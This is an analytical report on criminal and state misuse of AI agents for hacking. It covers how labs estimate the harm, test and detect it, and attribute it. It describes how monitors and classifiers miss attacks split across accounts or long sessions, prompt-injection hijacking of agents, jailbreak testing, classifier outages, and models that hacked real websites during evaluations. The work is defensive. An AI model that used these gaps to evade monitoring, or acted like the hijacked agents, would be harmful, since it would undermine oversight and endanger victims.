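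GTG-10007 was a Chinese-speaking group that included two computer science undergraduates. It targeted about 50 organisations, took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, and got into a retailer's live systems. Its agents also searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and one of these searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. These flaws may eventually do more harm than the break-ins, but that harm is still only potential, and some of the flaws may not be exploitable.

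Ranking these groups by the number of organisations they targeted would be a mistake. Many of the 50 organisations on the students' list lost nothing, while a single breach at a software provider exposed 200, and another supplier breach in the same report exposed data from thousands. When a few incidents cause most of the damage, multiplying the number of cases by a typical loss gives an estimate that is far too low in a year with one such breach and too high in most others.

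The harm from a break-in depends more on whose data the attacker takes and what they do with it than on how autonomously the agent acted. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026), Anthropic concluded that states have lost the skill advantage they once had over lone criminals. The best support for this is another case from the report, in which a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14. Those results are remarkable for one person, but Anthropic selected the case for that reason, and the case doesn't show how many lone attackers tried something similar and failed.

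### Why no cyber cases involved the strongest models

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which are more capable than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models used in these cases. Anthropic says safeguards on the stronger models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. If that is why it found no such activity, it is a strong argument for spending on safeguards.

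The stronger models are also newer, so attackers had less time to misuse them. And the older ones were evidently good enough to break into companies within hours. Or perhaps some attackers did use the stronger models and Anthropic didn't notice. One group used a Fable or Mythos-class model for distillation, which is some evidence against a simple lack of access. But that group only wanted the model's answers and might never have made a request that the cyber safeguards would block.

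How much a lab can infer from finding no cases with the new models depends on how much people used them. Suppose the older models produced 800 cases in a year and the new ones had 1% as much use. At the same rate of misuse, the new models should have produced about eight cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 3,000 (e⁻⁸). With only 0.1% as much use, the expected number is 0.8 and the chance of seeing none is 45%. A lab can do this calculation with its own usage figures. It can also count the cyber requests that its safeguards blocked. Many blocked requests would suggest that the safeguards stopped attackers, while few would suggest that attackers hardly tried.

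### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft see

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that AI let attackers do familiar things faster but didn't give them new offensive abilities. A February 2026 report of the same name added that attackers combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different stages of an operation. In that case each AI company sees only part of the operation, and two companies might each count the same harm in full.

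OpenAI's reports on influence campaigns show that the harm a campaign does can differ greatly from the AI's contribution to it. OpenAI rates these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for posts that stay within one community, to Category Six. In October 2026 it banned a Russian operation that it placed in Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted. The operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI usually didn't see them use it for the campaign's content.

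OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the reverse case. Operators in China used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons, but most of the posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI put the campaign in Category One. A lab that ranked campaigns by the number of messages ChatGPT wrote would put this one above the Russian one.

Google has evidence from its own model, Gemini, and from Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first case in which Google believes criminals used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. Google doesn't believe they used Gemini. They planned to attack many victims at once, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the flaw first. The attack could therefore have done a great deal of harm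 but may have had no victims. Google also notes that attackers, like other users, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting.

Microsoft sees attacks mainly from the victims' side. Its 2026 Digital Defense Report says that attacks became faster and advanced capabilities cheaper between July 2025 and June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports that attackers with AI now find logins, move through a network and take out data in minutes rather than days. Microsoft's researchers say none of these methods is new.

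The share of incidents that began with an attack on a public-facing application rose from 15% to 24%, and the share that began with phishing rose from 7% to 23%. AI probably contributed to both increases, but a share can rise because other kinds of incidents have become rarer, even if the number of these attacks stays the same.

Victim data like Microsoft's include attacks that used stolen accounts, free models or no AI at all, so they are a useful check on a lab's own records. If one kind of break-in doubles across the economy while the lab's bans for that misuse stay level, attackers may be using other models, or the lab may be missing them. The lab can't tell which from the victim data, because a company rarely knows what model its attacker used.

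### Working out what the agent added

Anthropic uses *uplift* to mean how much more harm an attacker does with AI than without it, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. In an estimate, speed can be how quickly the attacker finishes, scale can be the number of victims, and depth can be how much the attacker gets from each victim.

The analyst should first establish what happened. If an agent invents successes, they will appear in the lab's records, so an analyst who reads only the transcripts will count break-ins that never took place. Victims can confirm what they lost, and the analyst should list unconfirmed losses separately. For example, one of the ShinyHunters suspects claimed to be able to control electric car chargers in people's homes, and Anthropic reports this only as a claim.

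The next step is to estimate what the attackers would have done without the agent. This is harder because nobody can rerun the operation without it, but the group's history and staff give some idea. A rough judgement of the four main cases might look like this.

| Operation | Without an agent | What the agent probably added |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (Chinese state espionage) | Much the same, with about ten people | Scale: many targets at once with fewer staff |
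| GTG-20006 (Russian espionage) | Many of the same targets, since such groups already built their own tools | Speed: new versions of its programs as soon as defenders recognised the old ones |
| GTG-50014 (extortion) | Similar thefts, which ShinyHunters was already known for, but fewer | Speed and scale: data from many customers within hours or days |
| GTG-10007 (students and others) | Far less, though one student had worked at a security company | Depth and scale: constant research into products that are hard to study |

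The Russian group may have done the most serious damage of the four, but much of it would probably have happened without Claude. The students did less damage, though most of it may have depended on the agent.

This example uses invented figures to show how to quantify what the agent added. A criminal crew breaks into companies and demands ransoms. The lab's analysts estimate what the crew would do in a year with and without the agent.

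| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 10 | 20 |
| Share that defenders stop before any loss | 60% | 50% |
| Break-ins that cause a loss | 4 | 10 |
| Average loss | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Total loss | $2 million | $6 million |

The agent adds $4 million in losses. If the crew made 20 break-ins and nothing else changed, eight would cause a loss, for a total of $4 million, up from $2 million. Scale therefore accounts for $2 million of the increase. Because the crew also works faster, defenders stop only half the break-ins, so ten cause a loss, which adds $1 million. Greater depth raises each of those ten losses by $100,000, which adds the last $1 million. Speed also helps the crew fit 20 break-ins into a year, but the figure for scale already includes that benefit, so the analyst has to be careful not to count it twice.

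The harm attributed to the agent depends on what it is compared with. Compared with the crew using no AI, the agent adds $4 million in losses. If the crew could have caused $5 million in losses with a free model, this lab's agent adds only $1 million. A government can use the $4 million figure to measure AI's effect on crime. The lab should use the $1 million figure for its own budget, because that is all it can prevent by keeping this crew off its service.

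The lab then has to allow for the crews it hasn't caught. Suppose there is no good free model, so each crew adds $4 million of harm a year, and the lab bans 20 crews after an average of three weeks each. If those crews then give up, they have added about $5 million in total (20 × $4 million × 3/52). If the lab catches 80% of all crews, five more work undisturbed all year and add $20 million, for a total of about $25 million. If it catches only 20%, the uncaught crews number 80 and add $320 million, for a total of about $325 million.

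The lab has the same 20 case files in both situations. Nearly all the difference between them comes from crews that aren't in those files, so the estimate would improve a great deal with a better figure for the share of crews the lab catches, and hardly at all with more detail about the known cases. The estimate also assumes that the crews the lab misses resemble the ones it catches. If the missed crews are more skilled, even $325 million could be too low.

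Records of past misuse don't help estimate the harm from disasters that haven't happened. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company says its 2025 models were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can't give the same assurance about today's models.

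A lab should estimate this kind of harm separately, by multiplying a small probability by a very large loss. If misuse of its agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $100 million, four times the lower estimate for all the extortion crews. The lab would have to get that probability from biologists and from tests of the model, since its banned accounts contain almost no evidence about it.

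## Testing how much agent misuse a lab can detect

The harm estimate for the extortion crews ranged from $25 million to $325 million a year because the lab didn't know what share of the crews it was catching. To find that share, a lab can work out what each of its detection layers can detect, measure how well the layers do on test cases, and then look for evidence of what got past all of them.

### What each layer sees

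Before a new customer sends any requests, the company can check the payment card, the country and any links to banned accounts. These checks stop some banned users from coming back, but they don't help when someone uses an established customer's account. Anthropic reports that one of the ShinyHunters suspects did this for about three weeks, using a stolen API key to attack other organisations.

Next, classifiers read each request and answer and can block them immediately. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic now runs classifiers on its most capable models to stop prohibited cyber activity, such as developing ransomware. A classifier can recognise a plainly harmful request, but it will miss one that is harmful only because of what the user did earlier or plans to do later.

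A *probe* is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe needs very little extra compute and can raise an alarm halfway through an answer. But each probe works only with the model it was trained on, and it normally has access to just one conversation.

The fourth layer reviews many requests together, over days or across accounts. It can detect a campaign whose individual requests all look harmless, but it needs stored data and often finishes after the model has answered. Anthropic described a similar setup in 2025, in which fast classifiers block requests in real time and more powerful ones look for missed cases afterwards.

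Human investigators can do things that are hard to automate, such as checking whether a customer who claims to run a security firm really does, but they can't read many records. When Anthropic monitors its own internal use of Claude, its researchers read about 50 records a week, according to ai.rud.is.

The last layer is reports from victims and other companies. These can reveal misuse that the lab missed, but only if the victim notices the attack and somebody connects it to the lab's model. They also come late. One of the ShinyHunters suspects took over a company's cloud systems in three hours, and a lab has to rely mostly on the first three layers against someone that fast. The later layers can limit the damage and stop the next attack.

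### Why the separate steps look innocent

Suppose a user asks an agent to list the machines on a company's network, check which passwords still work, and copy a customer database to another server. The user could be a thief, an administrator moving the company to new equipment, or a *penetration tester*, whom the company pays to break in and report the weaknesses.

Anthropic calls such work "high-risk dual use" in describing the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. It says that whether the work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. The conversation may contain no reliable evidence of either. Anthropic therefore expected to block these actions on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit them to people it knows are legitimate. It also has a verification programme for security professionals, which moves part of the decision from the classifier back to the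 account checks. This helps honest testers but makes a verified account more valuable to steal.

Even when the whole conversation makes the purpose clear, the monitor has to detect the misuse in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a simulated agent that commits to sending a fake login email at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor would have no evidence of misuse at message 1, and an alarm at message 71 would come too late because nobody can recall the data. The paper calls the interval between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal the *harm window*.

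Misuse is harder to detect when an attacker divides the work between several accounts, because no single conversation contains the whole sequence. Anthropic identified the GTG-1002 campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

### Keeping data for longer

A company can link sessions only if it has kept them. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic's main argument is that hacking campaigns and weapons development can consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. It also says it has seen attackers take over a customer's account or key and use it against that customer, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

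The objection comes from customers with zero-retention terms, under which the company doesn't keep their requests and answers. A hospital or bank may send the model confidential records, and a thief could steal a stored copy or a court could demand it. A writer at ai.rud.is expects some highly regulated customers to leave Anthropic over the change. Nearly all the people whose data the company would keep have done nothing wrong, and the benefit goes largely to strangers who would otherwise be victims of misuse.

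Anthropic's point about stolen keys is the best answer to this, because it shows that customers are sometimes the victims. The company can also reduce the intrusion by restricting which staff can open stored conversations and by keeping the full text only when a first check finds something suspicious. But if that check misses a session, nobody can go back to it when a better classifier becomes available.

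Thirty days seems reasonable for catching campaigns, since it would cover the full three weeks in which the ShinyHunters suspect used the stolen key. It would be too short for investigating a fault that had gone unnoticed for most of a year, as one at Anthropic did.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

Malicious sessions are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a lab serves 10 million agent sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. A second stage, such as a larger model that reads each flagged session in full, then keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

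| | Malicious sessions | Innocent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | About 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second stage | About 86 | About 100 |

After the first stage, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real (95 of about 10,095). A lab that banned every flagged user would lose more than 100 innocent customers for each attacker. If an investigator needs 15 minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 2,500 hours. After the second stage, 46% of the alarms are real and checking them takes about 47 hours, but the lab misses about 14 malicious sessions, up from five after the first stage.

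A better catch rate wouldn't reduce the workload much. Raising the first stage's catch rate from 95% to 99% would find four more malicious sessions, while halving its false-alarm rate would eliminate 5,000 false alarms. The false-alarm rate is therefore usually the first number to look for in a vendor's or researcher's results.

A real second stage can be much worse at keeping true alarms. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses the filter Anthropic uses to monitor its own models' behaviour inside the company. The filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases tested it also discarded most of the true ones. If the lab in the example used a similar filter that kept 45% of true alarms, it might be left with 54 false alarms and 43 true ones. About 44% of its alarms would be true, nearly the same as before, but it would catch only half as many attackers.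 A lab that judges its filter by how often investigators find something wouldn't notice that it was missing the others.

### How well classifiers and probes do in tests

The best results on real traffic are for a different kind of misuse, requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking this help, which is mainly designed to stop *jailbreaks*, or ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic reports that the system's first generation of classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23% more computing and increased the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

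In the new version, a probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a separate classifier, and the system combines the scores from both. Anthropic ran it alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Outside testers then spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get past it. They found one serious weakness but no jailbreak that gave detailed answers to all eight test questions.

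Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in an earlier system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. So the new system is probably stronger, but a single round of testing can't establish by how much. It also needs only about 3.5% of the computing that the earlier one did, so a lab can run it on everything.

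Cyber misuse is harder to separate from ordinary work, because far more customers have a good reason to test a password than to ask about nerve agents. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting cyberattacks in requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes did about as well as using Gemini itself as the classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system that sent Gemini only the 8% of cases where the probe's result was uncertain did even better, although the error bars were wide.

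Google has deployed probes based on this work, but the tests exposed two weaknesses that matter for agents. Probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them, and agents produce very long conversations. None of the improvements helped much against attackers who keep adjusting their requests to get past the defence.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, which develops its own model, Beam, built a probe specifically for agents. They divided long agent sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had an AI judge label each chunk as harmful or safe. They trained the probe on more than a million chunks. On sessions not used in training, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, while a monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text caught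 72.7%. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of a set of deliberately difficult innocent sessions.

Because an AI judge wrote the labels, the 93.1% partly measures how well the probe agrees with another model. In a second test, the researchers replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had made on Beam. The share that succeeded fell from 8.27% to 0.56% with the probe running. But because the attacks were recordings, the attackers could not adapt to the probe. The overhead was again small. With 64 users at once and one extra processor for the probe, the model's output speed fell by 0.6%.

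Pramod and colleagues tested text-reading monitors on about 6,200 simulated agent transcripts. In some, a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Most monitors caught 78% to 96% of these when set to flag 10% of innocent sessions. But their first alarm came inside the harm window in only 14% to 50% of cases. Almost all the other first alarms came before the window, often at a preparatory step that did no harm by itself.

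An early alarm about a real attacker isn't bad for the victim, but an investigator who opens the case that early may find nothing that justifies a ban and let the user continue. The monitors also reacted strongly to alarming words. Most of the models used as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the sessions in which the agent refused the harmful request as soon as it came up. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A lab might see some of them as useful leads, since the user may try again after a refusal.

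In other transcripts, the user was innocent, but somebody had hidden a malicious instruction in an email or document the agent read. A monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation was barely better than chance at telling these hijacked sessions from innocent ones. When the researchers gave it the same text but asked it to judge what the agent was doing, it ranked a hijacked session above an innocent one 98.5% of the time. This change barely reduced its performance on the divided tasks. A lab that wants one monitor for both kinds of misuse should therefore have it judge the agent's actions.

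*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares accounts while they are in use, to detect campaigns spread over several of them. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then groups similar requests from different users, and when a group's accumulated suspicion is high enough, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together. About 99% of traffic never reaches this last step and is processed with almost no delay.

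The researchers hid simulated campaigns among innocent conversations and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests. With 10 innocent conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of innocent conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%.

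Comparing accounts clearly helps, but the advantage shrinks as innocent traffic grows. The lab with 10 million sessions has 100,000 innocent ones for every malicious one, a thousand times the ratio in the harder of these tests. It would probably have to narrow the traffic before comparing accounts, for example to sessions in which an agent interacts with somebody's network.

The next table applies each false-alarm rate to 10 million innocent sessions.

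| Test | What the system caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues: weapons questions | Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | At most 0.05% of queries | Up to 5,000, with one query per session |
| Brown and colleagues: campaigns across accounts | 65.8% of campaigns | 1.47% of conversations | 147,000 |
| Alfano and colleagues: cyber misuse by agents | 93.1% of harmful chunks | Up to 5% of difficult sessions | Up to 500,000 |
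| Pramod and colleagues: divided tasks | 78–96% of harmful sessions, for most monitors | Up to 10% of sessions | Up to 1 million |

Some of these totals are too pessimistic because Alfano and colleagues chose innocent sessions that were hard to classify, and ordinary traffic should set off fewer alarms. But the first row is too optimistic for agents, which may send hundreds of queries in a session. With 200 queries and a 0.05% chance of a false alarm on each, about 9.5% of innocent sessions would have at least one (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). The real figure would be lower because false alarms tend to fall on the same few users, but a lab should always check whether a rate is per query or per session.

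The false-alarm rates in all three agent tests are well above the 0.1% in the worked example. A lab could reach 0.1% by raising the alarm threshold, but it would then catch less misuse than these tests suggest. For now, a cyber alarm on an agent session is a reason to look more closely or to pause a risky action, but it is seldom enough to justify a ban.

### Two cases where the classifiers were off

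All of these tests assume that the classifier is running. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes two cases in which it wasn't.

Anthropic pays outside firms to supply people who talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no alarms reached anyone who might have noticed that nothing was being blocked. The outside firms had vetted the workers, but Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have got hired at one of them.

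After finding the fault, Anthropic used its Claude Sonnet 5 model to screen everything the people had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, and building a weapon would take sustained help over weeks.

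That seems a fair conclusion about these particular people. The fault is more worrying, because it lasted eleven months at a company that had built some of the best classifiers available. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. It has raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

In the second case, a few data-labelling contractors obtained an API key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, again without the classifiers that block biological misuse. The access ran through the contractors' environment and bypassed the service customers normally use. Anthropic ended it within 90 minutes of the outside tip. That response time would look excellent on its own, but a lab should also measure the time from the start of the misuse to the first alarm.

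A lab's overall catch rate is the classifier's catch rate multiplied by the share of malicious traffic the classifier checks. If a classifier catches 95% of the malicious traffic it checks and covers 90% of that traffic, the lab catches 85.5%. Attackers who discover the uncovered part will move there, and the overall rate will fall much further. Coverage can be very uneven. Anthropic's internal monitoring fully checks some of the most common agent traffic, but the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating all happened in a category where it checked only 0.2%, according to ai.rud.is.

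To test for gaps like these, the lab can send a harmless request every day through each route into the model, including those for contractors and staff. The request is designed to set off the classifier, so if no alarm arrives, something is switched off. In the vendor case, this test would have taken almost no effort and could have found the fault on the first day.

### Estimating the misuse nobody noticed

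In a red-team exercise, people the lab trusts try to misuse its agents under controlled conditions. To measure detection, the lab can mix their sessions into normal traffic without telling the investigators. If it plants 200 sessions and the investigators find 150, its catch rate for that kind of misuse is about 75%, give or take six percentage points. The exercise tests the whole process, including whether anyone acts on the alarm and how long that takes.

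A test's result depends on how well the testers imitate real attackers. A lab's own staff tend to try what they already know about, so outsiders are valuable. Anthropic says government testers from the US and UK found weaknesses in its safeguards, and that one of their automated systems developed a weaker jailbreak into an effective one. In thezvi's judgment, the UK testers are much better at this than Anthropic's other sources. Automated testers can also run far more test sessions than people can. Alfano and colleagues built one that got Beam to carry out 84 of 100 harmful cyber tasks, with up to 256 tries at each.

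Retrospective scans look for real misuse in stored sessions. Reading a random sample is nearly useless when misuse is rare. If investigators read 10,000 random sessions and find nothing malicious, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 malicious sessions in 10 million. Running a newer, stronger classifier over everything the lab has kept works better. After related failures at OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents it had missed in which its models hacked real websites.

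Such a scan can miss incidents too. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic whether it could confirm that those three incidents were the only ones. A lab can partly answer that question by checking how the scan did on sessions it already knows about. In the biological review, the scan flagged 378 transcripts from safety testing. If Anthropic's records showed that 500 such transcripts (an invented number) deserved a flag, the scan would have caught about 76% of them. At that rate, the 62 unexplained transcripts it flagged would suggest that it missed about 20 others.

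Victims provide the most independent check, because they discover attacks without using the lab's classifiers. Suppose investigators working for victims identify 20 crews that used the lab's model, and the lab had already banned 12 of them. That suggests the lab catches 60% of such crews, but with only 20 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

If the lab has banned 20 crews in all, it has missed about 36 at the low end of that range and about five at the high end. At $4 million of added harm per crew, 36 missed crews would cost their victims about $144 million a year, and five would cost them about $20 million. The range is still wide, but it is much narrower than the lab's starting range, and each new report from a victim narrows it further.

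The 60% estimate is probably too high. Careless attackers are easier for both victims and the lab to find, so the cases victims report will overrepresent those the lab also caught. Since victims rarely know which model an attacker used, a lab can improve the estimate by sharing technical traces of its known cases with incident-response firms and asking for any of their own cases that don't match.

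## Finding out who is behind the misuse

When a lab catches an agent breaking into a company, it knows which account gave the instructions, but often not who was using the account. Finding that out is called *attribution*. It involves working out which accounts belong together, which person or group runs them, and whether that person or group is acting for a state or an employer.

An investigation can answer the first two questions and still fail to answer the last. Anthropic describes an operation that used Claude to write political articles for about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms. The sites shared hosting, and the operators had registered all the domains from France within ten weeks, so investigators could connect the sites to a single Claude account. They traced the account to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites' politics seemed to depend on who was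 paying, but Anthropic couldn't confirm who the clients were, and it found no evidence that a government directed the work.

### Evidence that links accounts to people

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Payment records | Several accounts share a card | The card may be stolen |
| Network and device records | Several accounts use the same server or computer | Unrelated customers of one VPN or reseller share addresses |
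| Language and nicknames | Where a user may come from, and where else they are active | Many countries share a language, and a model can translate |
| Working hours and holidays | A time zone and a national calendar | Spies, students and criminals in one country keep similar hours |
| Targets | Whose interests the work serves | Several states, or a criminal with a buyer, may want the same data |
| Overlap with known operations | A group that investigators already track | Groups copy each other and use the same public tools |

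Payment, network and device records are most useful for linking accounts to each other. To identify the person behind the accounts, investigators often depend on that person's mistakes. One suspected ShinyHunters criminal used several nicknames, exposed the address of their own server, and registered a web domain that imitated the French national police. Investigators can search for details like these outside the lab's records.

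Outsiders sometimes help a lab identify who is behind misuse. The All Eyes on Wagner project tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation that worked through a radio station in the Central African Republic. The project's researchers also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved, which a lab can seldom do from its own records.

### What "high confidence" means

US intelligence agencies separate how probable a judgement is from how good the evidence for it is. In their analytic standards, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. "High confidence" describes the evidence and usually means good information from several independent sources, though the agencies warn that a high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. AI companies have borrowed the phrase "high confidence", but no common standard binds them, so readers have to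 look at the reasons a company gives.

Anthropic gave almost no evidence when it blamed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign on a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025. A month later, Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, explained at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing why it was highly confident. The company had technical evidence from the network the group used to hide its location, and the targets matched those of earlier Chinese state operations. The operators also kept to the Chinese workday, stopped for lunch and took Chinese national holidays off.

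The working hours are good evidence that the operators were in China, but a private Chinese gang might keep the same hours. The targets are better evidence of a state sponsor. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds between a state team and a private gang, and thinks a state team would be four times as likely to choose these targets. The odds become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If the network evidence is independent of the targets and is also four times as likely with a state team, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. A second clue that only repeats the first would leave the probability at 80%.

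The network evidence may well be the strongest of the three, but outsiders can't judge it because Anthropic shared the technical details only with partners.

### From a Claude account to Russian intelligence

Anthropic used more cautious wording in its attribution of GTG-20006, which spied on Ukrainian and European governments. It calls its finding "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Anthropic's own evidence includes a Russian-speaking operator nicknamed JackPoterz and a list of targets that would interest the Russian state.

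Much of the public reporting comes from Microsoft (2026), which described a campaign against hotel guests in July. The attackers tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems so that guests' internet traffic went to the attackers' servers. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2945 and considers it a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard.

The technique alone might have pointed to a different Russian agency. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (April 2026) describes similar redirection through home and small-office routers by Forest Blizzard, a group from Russian military intelligence. Microsoft still attributed the hotel campaign to Midnight Blizzard because other habits matched. Storm-2945 tricked people into approving logins much as another Midnight Blizzard sub-group had in 2025. It also copied email in a similar way, approached people through messaging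 apps and targeted the same sort of victims.

Attributing the Claude account to the SVR therefore depends on several inferences, and each could be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance that Anthropic and Microsoft are describing the same group, an 85% chance that this group belongs to Midnight Blizzard, and a 95% chance that Midnight Blizzard is the SVR. The attribution then has about a 77% chance of being correct (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95), which is "likely" on the intelligence agencies' scale. The conclusion is less certain than the weakest inference unless all the others are certain.

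Good evidence links the two companies' findings. Both describe the tampering with hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic lists malware named CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware posing as a "Cloud Sync Service". But the two accounts aren't fully independent, since Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation.

### Two students in Changsha

Anthropic learned an unusual amount about the individuals behind GTG-10007. It places the operators in the Chinese city of Changsha, where they probably live, and identifies two of them as undergraduates at a university in the same province. It also says that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this, but a user who asks the same agent for help with hacking and with job applications would reveal a lot about themselves.

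It is much less clear whether anyone employed the group. Anthropic calls the operation espionage. The group's agents scouted foreign governments' networks and collected military doctrine and defence reporting, which Anthropic says matched the priorities of state intelligence. But when the operators took a direct part in break-ins, they targeted only victims inside China, which a Chinese spy agency would have little obvious reason to want.

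The students might have been working for a contractor, building a portfolio for employers, or collecting material to sell. Anthropic names no sponsor, which seems right given this evidence. There is good evidence that at least part of the group were students in Changsha, but calling them Chinese state hackers would be a guess.

### Skill no longer points to a state

Investigators long treated a sophisticated operation as a sign of state backing and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals, as CyberScoop notes. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, because an agent can supply skills its user lacks.

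For example, suppose 100 groups in the world, 80 of them run by states, can break into a dozen organisations in a month. An investigator who sees such a campaign and knows nothing else could put the probability that a state is behind it at 80%. If agents then enable 300 more criminal and activist groups to do the same, that probability falls to 20% (80 out of 400), even though the states are as capable as before.

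Anthropic suggests that intent is now a better way than skill to tell states from other attackers. Intent is a useful clue when a group steals drone designs and never asks for money, but it is less useful when a state wants to look like a criminal gang, because sending a ransom demand takes almost no effort.

Agents also create some new evidence, because operators write standing instructions for them and reuse the files. In several influence operations, Anthropic found such files repeated almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. A lab can use the repeated text to link accounts that have different payment cards and addresses, if the operators wrote it themselves. Several groups ran their attacks on public frameworks such as PentAGI, and matching text from those frameworks is weak evidence of a link because anyone can download it.

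### Proxy resellers

A *proxy reseller* passes its customers' requests to a model through a pool of accounts, often fraudulent or stolen. The lab sees the reseller's accounts but not the customers, so it can correctly link every account in the pool and still not know which customer sent a harmful request.

A reseller might spread the requests of 1,000 customers evenly over 50 accounts. An attacker who sends 1% of the requests would make up about 1% of the traffic on each account, so each account would look mostly innocent. If the lab bans one account, the attacker loses a fiftieth of their capacity until the reseller opens another. Banning all 50 would stop the attacker for longer, but would also cut off the other 999 customers, some of whom may have thought they were buying a legitimate discount.

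Organisations also share these pools of accounts. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi of copying its models, and it found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi on accounts it had linked to Alibaba. So any particular request may not have come from the pool's largest user.

Some resellers cheat their customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. A customer could then appear in Anthropic's records as the source of somebody else's attack.

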